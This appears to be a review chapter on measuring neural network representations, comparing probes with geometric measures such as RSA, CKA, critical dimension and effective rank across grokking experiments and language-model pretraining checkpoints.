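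They then checked whether the network represented intermediate steps towards the hard feature more strongly than the feature itself. The four relevant inputs can form 16 patterns, so they repeated the regression with a separate label for each pattern. Any function of those four inputs is a linear function of these labels, so the regression captures every intermediate step that depends only on those inputs.

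| Training | Variance explained by the hard feature itself | Variance explained by all 16 input patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Far below the easy feature | Still well below the easy feature |
| Hard feature first | Closer, but still below | About equal, sometimes slightly above |

The gap disappeared only with both changes. However, the 16-pattern measure overstates the variance explained by the hard feature, because it also counts traces of the raw inputs that are unrelated to computing it. In an untrained network, the 16 patterns already explained more variance than the easy feature did.

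A feature's prevalence also affected how much variance it explained. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. Accuracy was perfect on all four, but the rarer features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. They attribute this to the network learning a rare feature later because it effectively receives fewer updates. Part of the effect may instead come from the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula above, which is 0.25 for a feature present in half the inputs and 0.09 for one present in a tenth. Even if the network separated presence from absence equally well for both, the rare feature would explain only 36% as much variance.

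To test the effect of output position, they used transformers that read a string of letters and then reported eight features one after another. Features that came earlier in the output explained more variance in the layer just before the output, but position made little difference in the part of the network that reads the input. In another task, with English sentences, a feature with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject, explained more variance near the output than a feature with two values, such as whether the noun was singular or plural.

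Easy features do not always have the advantage. Residual networks, in which connections carry activations past some layers unchanged, learned to classify colour before shape, but shape eventually explained more variance. Colour and texture regained the advantage when the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the number of classes to two. In the small networks, the hard feature also gained a slight advantage when the researchers combined some common optimisers with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. This happened only at the very end of training, and the easy feature still dominated when accuracy on the hard one was between 90% and 95%.

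### When RSA groups the wrong networks together

The features that explain the most variance largely determine the distances that RSA compares. Hermann and Lampinen had already found that a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone and much less similar to one trained on the hard feature alone, though it computed both.

Lampinen and colleagues extended the comparison to many pairs of features, with five networks for each pair. Two networks that both computed a pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to networks that computed only easy ones. The problem remained when they replaced Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which ignores vector length.

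The image experiments gave a similar result. Two networks from separate training runs had an RSA score of 0.62 when trained to identify shape and 0.41 when trained on the harder texture task. Two untrained networks also scored 0.62. A researcher who uses the similarity between separately trained networks as a baseline would therefore need a different baseline for each task.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed mathematically that RSA can mislead even without a hard feature. They studied networks with two linear layers. The second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer, so the distances between inputs in the hidden layer can change while every output stays the same. They found that RSA reliably reflects what such networks compute only if another constraint fixes those distances, such as a requirement to keep the weights small.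 Requiring robustness to noise in the weights also fixes them, but requiring good performance on new data does not.

RSA and CKA also depend on how a network packs its features into neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with more features than neurons, so each neuron has to carry several. If two networks pack the same 1,000 features into 100 neurons randomly and independently, the paper's formula gives an expected CKA of only about 0.09. In its simulations, pairs of networks that shared all their features sometimes scored lower than pairs that shared only some but packed their features less tightly. Real networks with similar training may pack their features similarly, which would reduce the effect.

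### Why easy features take up more variance

In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues traced the gap to two causes, which *Representation biases* explains more fully. One is learning order, because networks tend to favour the features they learn first, and they usually learn simple features first.

The other is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. XOR, for example, is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute it as "at least one is true, but not both", or as "the first is true and the second is not, or the reverse". These methods use different intermediate steps and discard different information, so no transformation can fully convert one resulting representation into the other. But all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are linear transformations of one another. Having several methods available lets a network spread a hard computation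 over many dimensions, each with little variance. Different networks can also use different methods, which would explain why networks trained on the same hard task look dissimilar.

Closing the gap required both training the hard feature first and counting all 16 patterns, which supports this account. Lampinen and colleagues say the two causes explain most, but not all, of the bias. The account does not predict the residual networks' preference for shape or provide a practical correction. Using the 16-pattern measure requires knowing in advance exactly which inputs the hard feature depends on, which is rarely possible for a language model.

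### Reading geometric change during training

The training curves of Lampinen and colleagues show how a metric could mislead someone studying learning dynamics. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered that feature, and grew especially fast while accuracy on the hard feature was improving most rapidly. Someone tracking this variance would correctly conclude that the network was learning something then, but could easily misidentify what it was learning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that learning the hard feature increases the variance explained by the easy one, but they do not explain how. They measured variance on a fixed scale, so some of the growth may be a general increase in activations, which would not affect CKA or Procrustes distance after scaling.

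A network can also learn a hard feature while its representation changes little. Suppose the easy feature accounts for 50% of a layer's variance, the hard feature appears as a new, uncorrelated direction with 5%, and nothing else changes. The accuracy of a probe for the hard feature would rise from chance to 100%, but CKA between the checkpoints before and after the change would be at least 0.995. In this case the probe is the more sensitive measure, the opposite of what Saphra and Lopez reported.

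The share of a layer's variance explained by known variables can reveal learning that a probe misses. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) generated data from two known variables and passed it through trained and random networks. Linear probes recovered both variables almost perfectly from either kind of network once the layer had about 100 neurons. But in layers of 1,024 neurons, the variables explained only about 20% of the variance in random networks, compared with 78% in trained ones. The measure also depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, which raised the trained figure to 99% without changing how well the probes recovered the variables.

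The two measures can even move in opposite directions. Kutluozen and colleagues also compared three sizes of the image model DINOv3 on artificial scenes with known object positions. A linear readout recovered a larger share of the position information from the largest model than from the smallest (0.914 versus 0.855), but position explained a smaller share of the layer's variance (0.169 versus 0.257). Larger models may represent more things besides position.

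Lampinen and colleagues (2025) consider the objection that "bias" is the wrong word, since differences in variance reflect real differences in what the network computes and how it learned. They are sympathetic to this objection but reply that the differences still lead researchers to wrong conclusions. They warn of a streetlight effect, in which a field concentrates on features that produce strong signals and overlooks others that matter just as much.

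The objection has some force for learning dynamics, because a feature's variance might indicate when the network learned it. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Bethune and colleagues, 2024) reports that complex features tend to emerge later in training in a network trained on ordinary photographs, which suggests that the usual order is not an artefact of artificial data. Still, variance at the end of training is weak evidence of the order in which features were learned. The easy feature dominated even when the network had learned the hard one first, and prevalence, output position and the number of possible values also affect variance. With labels for each feature, a researcher can measure directly when it becomes decodable.

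A feature's difficulty might also affect the path a representation takes during training, instead of its final arrangement. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) varied how many independent factors a network had to combine to get the right answer. When the task required more factors, the network's representation took a less direct path from checkpoint to checkpoint. This held whether networks were compared at the same performance or after the same amount of training. An indirect path may therefore indicate a complex computation, but it does not identify which one.

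### Where linear probes also fail

A linear probe could find the hard feature in the 2024 experiment because the probed layer fed directly into a linear output. It may not find the feature in earlier layers. Suppose a layer has computed whether $W + X$ is odd and whether $Y + Z$ is odd, but has not yet combined the two results. The hard feature does not correlate with either result, so a standard linear probe for it would score at chance, as it would on the raw inputs. Over a series of checkpoints, the probe's accuracy could stay flat while the network learned most of the computation, then rise suddenly when it learned the last step.

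A nonlinear probe could detect these intermediate results, but it might also perform the missing step itself, a risk that *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes for any sufficiently powerful probe. In an experiment by Hermann and Lampinen, however, nonlinear probes did little better than a linear one. An easy and a hard feature both predicted the same label, and the linear probe could reliably decode the hard feature only when the network relied on it.

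A probe may learn a simpler feature than the intended nonlinear one, even when the nonlinear feature is linearly decodable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a small network in which a linear readout could recover both an input feature and its XOR with another input, but the XOR required much larger weights. If the two coincide in a probe's training data, the usual penalty on large weights favours the simple feature, even if the researcher meant to probe for the XOR.

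Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how weakly a system's representations can be related to its computations. This technique lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so at every step a system can use information that no simple probe could read. It is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that similar practical constraints may push neural networks towards more readable representations.

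## Small training runs measured with both methods

Small networks take little compute to train, so researchers can save hundreds of checkpoints and measure each one in several ways. Three studies from 2026 applied both probes and geometric measures to the same checkpoints. They test the 2018 conclusion more closely than comparisons of finished networks do, because they follow the same network as it learns. In one set of runs, a probe's results levelled off while the geometry kept changing, as in 2018. In another, a trained probe's results changed far more than fixed measurements of the same layer did.

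### Grokking, encoders and readouts

Some networks reach near-perfect accuracy on their training data while doing no better than chance on new data. Much later, and often suddenly, they learn to handle new data too. Researchers call this grokking. During the delay, accuracy doesn't show whether the hidden layers are improving. Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that these layers hardly change at first. In their account, the output layer initially fits the training data using features from the random initial weights, and the hidden layers learn better features only later.

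Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, tested this account by splitting each network into two parts:

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(x).$$

The encoder $\phi$, which is the network through the last hidden layer, turns an input $x$ into that layer's representation. The readout $W$, the final linear layer, turns the representation into one score per class. A linear probe on the last hidden layer has the same form as $W$, so comparing their accuracy shows how well the network uses its representation. If the probe is much more accurate than the network on new inputs, the encoder already separates the classes and the readout causes the extra errors.

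The training runs used small fully connected networks and one-block transformers on three tasks: adding two numbers modulo 113, composing two permutations of five objects, and finding the parity of three particular bits in a string of 40. In the permutation task, for example, the fully connected network trained on 6,000 of the 14,400 possible pairs and had to generalize to the rest.

### Critical dimension

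Their main geometric measure was critical dimension. To compute it, one takes the activation vectors of two classes, projects them onto a random subspace of $n$ dimensions, and checks whether a hyperplane still separates them. Repeating this with many projections and many pairs of classes gives the probability $p(n)$ that the classes remain separable. For a layer of $N$ neurons, the critical dimension is

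$$N_{\text{crit}} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(1 - p(n)\big).$$

This is usually close to the smallest $n$ at which $p(n)$ reaches one half. A low value means the classes stay separable even when a projection discards most of the dimensions.

Critical dimension is therefore a demanding test of linear separability, which linear probes also measure. A linear probe is trained to find the one direction that best separates the classes, while critical dimension depends on how many random low-dimensional projections of the layer separate them. Its definition assumes that the classes are linearly separable in the full layer, which Chou and colleagues ensured by sampling only 30 points per class. In a layer with more than 60 neurons, a hyperplane can separate almost any two sets of 30 points, whether or not the network has learned anything. By a 1965 result of Cover's, 60 points with no structure would have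 a critical dimension of about 30, half their number. Lower values indicate that the classes have some structure.

A two-dimensional example shows how critical dimension can change while a probe's accuracy does not. Suppose two classes have normal distributions centred at $(\mu, 0)$ and $(-\mu, 0)$, with standard deviation $\sigma_1$ along the first axis and $\sigma_\perp$ along the second. If one projects the points onto a line at an angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the best possible accuracy is

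$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_\perp^2\tan^2\theta}}\right).$$

With $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma_1 = 1$, a probe whose direction is fitted reaches 97.7% accuracy for any $\sigma_\perp$. Along a line at 45 degrees, accuracy is also 97.7% when $\sigma_\perp = 0.1$, but falls to 92.1% when $\sigma_\perp = 1$ and to 57.9% when $\sigma_\perp = 10$. Critical dimension rises as $\sigma_\perp$ grows. CKA with the labels changed similarly when the word-frequency signal grew in the two-neuron layer.

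*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) had tested a closely related measure on two-layer networks. The networks were trained at several settings that controlled how much the hidden layer's features could change, so the correct ranking of the settings was known. In the 2026 repeat of this experiment, test accuracy was nearly identical at all five settings. Critical dimension ranked the settings correctly throughout training, but CKA with the labels sometimes ranked them wrongly.

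### Progress before accuracy rises

In the 2026 runs, critical dimension fell gradually throughout training. If the hidden layers had hardly changed before grokking, it would have stayed near its initial value until then and dropped afterward. Measured on training inputs, about 20% to 80% of the total fall came before grokking began, depending on the task and the network. On test inputs, the range was about 5% to 50%. Chou and colleagues also set an early starting point for grokking. In the addition and permutation tasks, they counted grokking as starting once test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum and stayed above that level for three checkpoints.

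The figures for test inputs are better evidence of useful learning, because a network that memorises its training examples may also draw those of the same class together. That would lower critical dimension on the training inputs without helping with new ones. The lowest test figure is 5%, so in that case nearly all the improvement on new inputs came after accuracy had begun to rise. Two of the three parity transformer runs included in the averages showed no clear grokking. The results count against the claim that the encoder does nothing before grokking, but how much it does varies widely.

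The case for early progress in these tasks rests on critical dimension rather than on a probe. Chou and colleagues also computed CKA between the last hidden layer and the labels, which they call the alignment of the last-layer neural tangent kernel. They showed that this quantity has a direct link to probing. Suppose one freezes the encoder and trains a new linear readout from zero, by gradient descent on squared error. With centred representations and balanced classes, the loss $\ell$ initially falls at the rate

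$$-\frac{d\ell}{dt} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(Y R R^\top Y^\top\big),$$

where $N$ is now the number of inputs, $R$ is their representation and $Y$ holds their labels, with one row per class. The right-hand side is proportional to the numerator of CKA. A high CKA with the labels therefore means that a probe would start learning quickly, though it does not determine how accurate the probe would eventually become.

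Before grokking, CKA with the labels was much higher on training inputs than on test inputs. In the permutation task, the gap peaked at about the time the network had memorised its training data, then shrank towards zero. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs with settings that prevented grokking. Chou and colleagues infer that the readout was learning in a direction that favoured the training examples. However, the CKA formula does not include the readout's weights, so the gap is direct evidence only that the encoder grouped training inputs by label better than test inputs.

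*Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) trained networks with an extra signal that favoured the true structure of the task. Their representations of held-out inputs began to group by class thousands of epochs before accuracy jumped. One comparison network never formed this grouping, yet CKA between its checkpoints and its final state was high because its representation stopped changing once it had memorised the training data. High similarity to the final checkpoint can thus mean that a layer has finished learning, or that it stopped changing without learning anything general.

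### Digits and noisy labels

Earlier work had reported grokking in a network trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, using only 1,000 training images and initial weights several times larger than normal. Chou and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that, before test accuracy rose, the accuracy of a linear probe fell and critical dimension increased, so the encoder was getting worse by both measures. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which suggests that the readout was overfitting.

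They conclude that the delay was an artefact of the training recipe rather than slow, hidden progress. With normal initial weights and 10,000 training images, the delay and the warning signs disappeared. This control changed the weights and the amount of data together, so it does not show which was responsible.

Some of the agreement between the two measures may come from the probe's design. Chou and colleagues trained it for only 200 steps, with a strong penalty on large weights. Such a probe may not learn to use a low-variance direction, so its accuracy can depend partly on the layer's geometry. Accuracy might have fallen less with a probe trained to convergence.

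The closest parallel to the 2018 results came from a different experiment, in which the image classifier ResNet-18 was trained on photographs with 10% or 20% of the training labels replaced by wrong ones. Test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. While test accuracy was falling, a probe's accuracy on the correct labels levelled off, critical dimension rose and CKA with the labels fell. None of this happened when all the labels were correct.

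Chou and colleagues describe this as a deteriorating representation, but their own criterion requires probe accuracy to fall while critical dimension rises, and here probe accuracy only levelled off. The example with two normal distributions suggests that the best direction may have separated the classes as well as before, while fewer of the other directions separated them.

On this reading, both measures worked. The probe remained more accurate than the network, so at least part of the network's error came from a readout that did not make full use of the encoder. A researcher with only critical dimension might have blamed the encoder for that error. Critical dimension showed a loss of robustness that the probe's accuracy did not reflect, so a researcher with only the probe might have concluded that the encoder had stopped changing.

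Probe curves do not always level off in this way when labels are wrong. Ketha (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, used probes to follow networks as they memorised shuffled labels. The generalisation ability that the probes recovered from the layers largely peaked early in training, along with the network's own.

### Answers that a probe can read early

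Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each trained on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing numbers, finding parity, addition, multiplication and modular arithmetic. Every task had three levels of difficulty. Billa counted a task as learned once the network got the entire answer right at least half the time at three consecutive checkpoints.

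Billa also trained linear probes at checkpoints of the five smaller networks to predict the next correct token of the answer from the last layer. Each token was a single character. The table gives results for the smallest network on the middle level of difficulty, at the last checkpoint before it learned each task.

| Task | Network: complete answers correct | Probe: tokens correct |
|---|---|---|
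| Copying five digits | 0% | 81% |
| Comparing two numbers | 49% | 94% |
| Addition | 43% | 75% |
| Modular arithmetic | 46% | 79% |
| Multiplication | 44% | 76% |

Billa concludes that the hidden states contain information about the answer before the network can use it. However, the two columns are not directly comparable, because a complete answer is correct only if every token is. If errors on different tokens were independent, 81% accuracy per token would produce a correct five-digit copy only 35% of the time. For modular arithmetic, 79% accuracy per token would make 62% of two-token answers and 49% of three-token answers correct. The numerical answers in that task have at most two digits at this level, so some of the gap probably remains, but it is smaller than it appears in the table. Scoring the network's own predictions token by token would show how much of the gap remains.

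Some probes also scored highly before the network had been trained. Billa attributes this to the probe's own ability to map the input to a small number of possible outputs. The format of the answers may have helped too. In the comparison task, the network had to spell out "LESS", "EQUAL" or "GREATER" one letter at a time. Once the first letter is in place, it determines the rest, so a probe could get most tokens right without comparing the numbers.

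A probe's improvement since initialisation is better evidence of learning than its raw score, because it subtracts what the probe scored on the untrained network. In the smallest network, with two layers, the probes for addition, multiplication and sorting improved 3 to 11 times as much in the last layer as in the first. Effective rank fell furthest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and network that Billa tested. Both methods therefore show that the change was concentrated near the output, even if the probes' absolute scores are hard to interpret.

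### Whether effective rank gives advance warning

Billa claims more broadly that geometry changes before behaviour does. Early in training, the effective rank of the last layer collapsed for every task and then recovered. On the tasks Billa classed as hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), the rank reached its lowest point before the network learned the task. This held in all 54 combinations of task, network size and random seed.

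This perfect record is easy to achieve because the collapse came so early. It took place in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps for all eight tasks in all six networks. In the main runs, no network learned a hard task at the middle level before step 2,600, so any event in the first thousand steps would have come first. For example, the learning rate reached its maximum at step 1,000 in every run, but that is not a sign that a network is about to learn multiplication. Changes in two measures of the loss and its gradients also came before every hard task that the smallest network learned, although Billa found these measures too noisy to use for monitoring.

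Billa labeled tasks "hard" partly because the networks learned them late, which adds to the problem. Effective rank early in training correctly ordered 93% of pairs containing one easy and one hard task, but among hard tasks alone it predicted the order of learning no better than chance. Billa accepts that the measure does not show when a network will learn one task relative to another, but argues that it does show whether the network will develop a capability.

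That narrower claim is also doubtful because of a check Billa ran on Pythia, a family of public language models with many saved checkpoints. Effective rank again collapsed early, but on seven standard benchmarks there was no measurable gap between the collapse and learning. Billa attributes this to the tasks being too easy. After screening seven more benchmarks, Billa chose a logical deduction test that the 2.8-billion-parameter model learned late. The model's accuracy was 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Its effective rank on these problems reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000, roughly 49,000 steps before the ability emerged.

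The 410-million-parameter model went through nearly the same collapse and recovery, also reaching its lowest point at step 32. Its accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%, so treating the pattern as a sign that the ability was coming would have given a false positive.

The order of events also depends on how one measures behaviour. A network can assign steadily more probability to the correct answer long before it gets complete answers right. Billa tried counting a task as learned when the log-probability of the correct answer had covered half the distance from its initial to its final value. By this measure, effective rank came first in all hard cases in the smallest network, but in only 22% of hard cases in the 85-million-parameter network.

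Billa rejects this definition because networks at that stage answered at most about 15% of questions correctly. That is a good reason not to say they had learned the task, but their behaviour could already have changed. Even with the original definition, the same analysis gives a rate of 89% for two of the larger networks, which is consistent with one failure in nine cases. The perfect record comes from the middle level of difficulty.

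The depth of the collapse may be more informative than its timing. For modular arithmetic, effective rank fell to about 2.0 in networks of every size, whereas for multiplication its lowest value was higher in larger networks. Billa links the 2.0 to a known way of computing modular sums by placing numbers on a circle, which takes two dimensions. But the networks generally reached this value well before they could do modular arithmetic, so the match could be a coincidence.

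*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) has a similar problem with timing. It followed the participation ratio, a relative of effective rank, in networks that learned modular addition. Kazanskii describes the ratio as staying high for most of training and collapsing near the point of grokking. But the ratio fell below half its initial value, Kazanskii's definition of collapse, after about 15,000 to 25,000 steps, while grokking came after about 250,000 to 500,000. An alarm set at that threshold would have gone off more than 200,000 steps before grokking.

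Kazanskii also penalized variance outside a chosen number of leading directions during training. With the best settings, this cut the average time to grokking from about 362,000 steps to about 7,000, which suggests the connection is more than a coincidence of timing. However, a network can also reduce this penalty by shrinking all its activations, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of using fewer dimensions.

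### Observers that never adapt

A new probe at each checkpoint can adjust to changes in the layer. If a property moves from one direction to another, the new probe finds it there and its score stays the same. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, compared such probes with observers that cannot adjust. For each network they drew 256 random directions $a_j$ before training, and at every checkpoint they recorded the projections

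$$q_j(x) = a_j^\top h(x),$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for input $x$. The directions never changed and had nothing to do with the property under study. Any change in their relation to that property must therefore come from the network.

The property was each example's eventual difficulty, defined as the finished network's loss or error on it. They trained networks to classify images, to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs, and to fill in a missing region of an image. At each checkpoint they fitted a ridge regression to predict difficulty from the whole activation vector. To score a single random direction, they divided its values into 20 groups, used the average difficulty of each group as the prediction, and tested these predictions on new data. The table gives the share of variance explained ($R^2$) at the start and end of training, averaged over five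 networks per task.

| Task | Trained probe | Fixed observers |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.005 → 0.189 | −0.001 → −0.0002 |
| Surface orientation | 0.097 → 0.190 | 0.028 → 0.064 |
| Filling in images | 0.064 → 0.201 | 0.001 → 0.005 |

In classification, the network's accuracy rose from 1% to 71%. The trained probe's score also improved greatly, while the fixed observers' scores stayed near zero, so the trained probe was clearly the more sensitive measure. In the other two tasks, scores rose with both methods. The trained probe's score gained more in absolute terms, but the fixed observers' scores grew by a larger factor.

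The fixed observers had little chance of detecting the change in classification. A random projection mixes all of a layer's directions, so it reflects a property strongly only when that property accounts for much of the layer's variance. If difficulty had exactly matched one of 192 uncorrelated directions of equal variance in this 192-neuron layer, a trained linear probe could have predicted it perfectly, but the squared correlation between difficulty and a random direction would have averaged only 1/192, or about 0.005.

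This makes the fixed observers a kind of representation metric. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk show that the share of the observers' combined variance that aligns with difficulty approximates

$$A = \frac{e^\top R R^\top e}{\lVert e \rVert^2\, \mathrm{Tr}(R R^\top)},$$

where $e$ lists the examples' difficulties minus their mean. Apart from its normalisation, this is CKA with difficulty as the label. In classification it stayed at about 0.002 throughout training. Difficulty became much easier to decode without becoming prominent in the layer's geometry, much like the hard features in the planted-feature experiments.

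In a stricter version, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk removed from both the activations and the random directions everything that the final output layer uses. The fixed observers' $R^2$ still rose in the surface and image-filling tasks, to 0.052 and 0.010, so some information about difficulty was in directions that the output layer does not use.

The choice of property probably favoured a rising curve. The finished network's errors determined which examples counted as difficult, and each checkpoint's representation tends to become more like the finished network's as training continues. The trained probe may have improved partly because its input layer increasingly resembled the layer that led to those errors. Measuring difficulty with a separately trained network would help to test this. The comparison also provides little evidence about metrics that compare whole representations, such as Procrustes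 distance or SVCCA.

### Comparing the probes' predictions

Probes can be used to follow training by comparing their predictions as well as their accuracy. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained image classifiers for 4,000 epochs and fitted a linear probe to each of several layers at many points during training. They then measured how often probes from different epochs chose the same class on 1.25 million artificial images, each made by blending three training photographs. Two probes can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so this comparison can detect changes that an accuracy curve would not show.

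Agreement between the probes broadly matched CKA between the same epochs. By both measures, the representation in the first layer of ResNet-18 became more like its random initial state late in training. CKA was high for this layer throughout, but agreement between the probes varied more widely and showed that the return towards the initial state was temporary. Sharon and Dar note that training the probes involves some randomness, which can cause disagreement. Training two probes on the same checkpoint would show how much disagreement comes from this randomness.

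## Checkpoint studies of language model pretraining

During pretraining, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. It picks up grammar, facts and much else from a single loss, whereas small networks learn a handful of tasks chosen by the researcher. Researchers have used probes to track pretraining since 2020, and more recently they have also measured effective rank, angles between probes, and the gradients of the loss.

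### Probe curves for ALBERT and RoBERTa

ALBERT is a variant of BERT whose layers share one set of weights and, like BERT, it is trained to predict hidden words. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology* (2020), Chiang, Huang and Lee trained ALBERT for a million steps and fitted linear probes for four tasks: parts of speech, constituents such as noun phrases, coreference, and semantic roles (who did what to whom). In the eighth layer, scores for parts of speech and constituents rose quickly over the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving. Scores for semantic roles peaked at about 150,000 steps and then fell slightly.

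The timing differed between layers. The layers nearest the output began with worse part-of-speech scores than those nearest the input and later overtook them, but their scores then fell. A falling score in one layer therefore does not necessarily mean that the whole network is losing the property.

Chiang and colleagues also tested how well ALBERT could reproduce words. It learned function words such as determiners and prepositions first, then verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and finally proper nouns. This fits the 2018 finding that gradients for closed-class words settled early. But on fill-in sentences testing facts about capitals, religions and native languages, accuracy barely changed for some relations and rose and fell for others, and the last checkpoint was not always the best.

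In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) retrained RoBERTa, a BERT-like model with 125 million parameters, for a million updates. They evaluated about 62 checkpoints using linear probes and tests of the model's own predictions.

| Kind of knowledge | Test | When RoBERTa learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic labels, such as part of speech | Linear probe on the layers | 97% of the improvement within 20% of the updates |
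| Grammar | Model prefers the grammatical sentence of a pair | 97% of the best score within 36% |
| Facts and common sense | Model fills a gap or ranks sentences | Mostly after more than half of the updates |
| Reasoning | Model picks the right word from two to five | Many tasks never learned |

The order was the same when RoBERTa was trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone. Part of it may come from differences between the tests. A trained probe can detect information that the model does not yet use in its predictions, which would make linguistic labels appear early. The grammar test uses no trained probe, and RoBERTa still passed it sooner than most tests of facts. But the grammar test only requires choosing the better of two sentences, which is easier than ranking one word above the entire vocabulary, as the test of facts requires.

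Chiang and colleagues, studying ALBERT, concluded that knowledge of the world does not generally improve as pretraining goes on, while Liu and colleagues, studying RoBERTa, found that it does. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of questions. The ALBERT study drew its facts from part of one collection, on which RoBERTa also levelled off quickly, but RoBERTa kept improving on two others.

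Both studies found that probe scores rose steeply early in training, then levelled off into a flat curve like the one in the 2018 LSTM study. ALBERT's long plateau was a fairly good guide to the model's usefulness, since its average score on a set of language-understanding benchmarks, after further training on each, rose only from 80.2 at step 250,000 to 81.5 at the end. RoBERTa's scores on benchmarks that require common sense, however, kept rising for much longer than its scores on linguistic probes.

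A pilot experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests another reason for the flat 2018 curve. When they replaced their linear probe with a nonlinear one, it scored much higher even on an untrained RoBERTa, in some cases almost as high as on any checkpoint. The 2018 probe also had a nonlinear layer, so its curve may have started too close to its maximum to rise much.

Fractions of training are not comparable across studies. In the RoBERTa run, 20% of the updates covered about 26 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the 2018 LSTM processed in all 50 epochs.

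### Angles between probes

Two probes from different checkpoints can have equal scores but read the property from different directions. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore compared the probes themselves as well as their scores. A linear probe for $c$ classes has a weight matrix with $c$ columns, which span a subspace of the layer's activation space. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are orthonormal bases for the subspaces of two probes, the angles between them are

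$$\vartheta_i = \arccos \sigma_i\big(Q_A^\top Q_B\big),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. An angle of 0° means that the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means that a direction in one has no counterpart in the other.

Unlike CKA or SVCCA, this comparison does not require the same inputs on both sides, so it can compare a part-of-speech probe with a sentiment probe trained on different sentences. The study combined the two methods, using probes to find the subspaces and angles to describe their arrangement.

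Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fitted 2,610 probes, covering nine tasks at 58 checkpoints of each of the five BERT runs. Scores for part of speech and topic converged early, while those for grammatical dependencies and coreference kept climbing until about step 100,000 of 2 million, and those for named entities rose after that too. Subspaces for related tasks overlapped throughout training, most strongly while the scores were rising fastest. The team concludes that related tasks first share information and later specialise.

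In their comparison of seeds, the angles were around 60° for models that started from the same weights but read slightly different text, and over 80° for models with different starting weights. The team takes this as evidence that the starting point affects representations more than small differences in data do. But two random ten-dimensional subspaces of BERT's 768-dimensional space would typically be about 83° apart. Different starting weights give a network different axes, so angles this large would appear even if both networks represented the task in the same way up to a rotation. CKA would ignore that rotation. Subspace angles are more informative within one run, where the checkpoints share their axes. Even there, some of the angle may come from fitting the probe, since several directions may predict the labels almost equally well.

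### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

Effective rank needs no probe or labels. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) computed it for checkpoints of Pythia and of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the research institute AI2. They ran 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's activation vector for each sequence's final token.

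From the covariance matrix of these vectors they took the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, the variances along its main directions, and computed two numbers. The first is RankMe with the variance shares $\lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ in place of the shares of singular values that Garrido and colleagues used, which usually gives a lower result. The other number is the exponent $\alpha$ in the power law

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}.$$

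A large $\alpha$ means that variance falls off steeply after the first few directions. It usually rises when effective rank falls.

The loss fell almost steadily during training, but effective rank did not. Li and colleagues divide its course into three phases.

| Phase | Effective rank | Behaviour during the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Collapses | Output is repetitive and ignores context |
| "Entropy-seeking" | Grows two- to threefold | Predictions increasingly match the statistics of short phrases |
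| "Compression-seeking" | Falls again | The match levels off or weakens slightly, and accuracy on factual questions jumps |

The pattern occurred in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in intermediate layers as well as the last, and with different evaluation texts. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 appeared to go through further expansion and compression late in training.

Li and colleagues used a simple statistical predictor to connect the phases to behaviour. It finds the longest stretch of the preceding text that also occurs in the training data and predicts the next token from what followed it there. In the test questions, that stretch was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between this predictor's probabilities and Pythia's rose during the expansion phase and peaked near its end. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved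 in both later phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose suddenly at about the time the correlation stopped rising. Li and colleagues infer that the model learns short phrases during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression.

### What a phase says about content

The measurements are better evidence of when these changes happened than of what the model was learning. TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, so the late jump might reflect stored facts rather than longer-range dependencies. Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa learned facts late, which is consistent with this explanation. Effective rank does not show what information the representations contain, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

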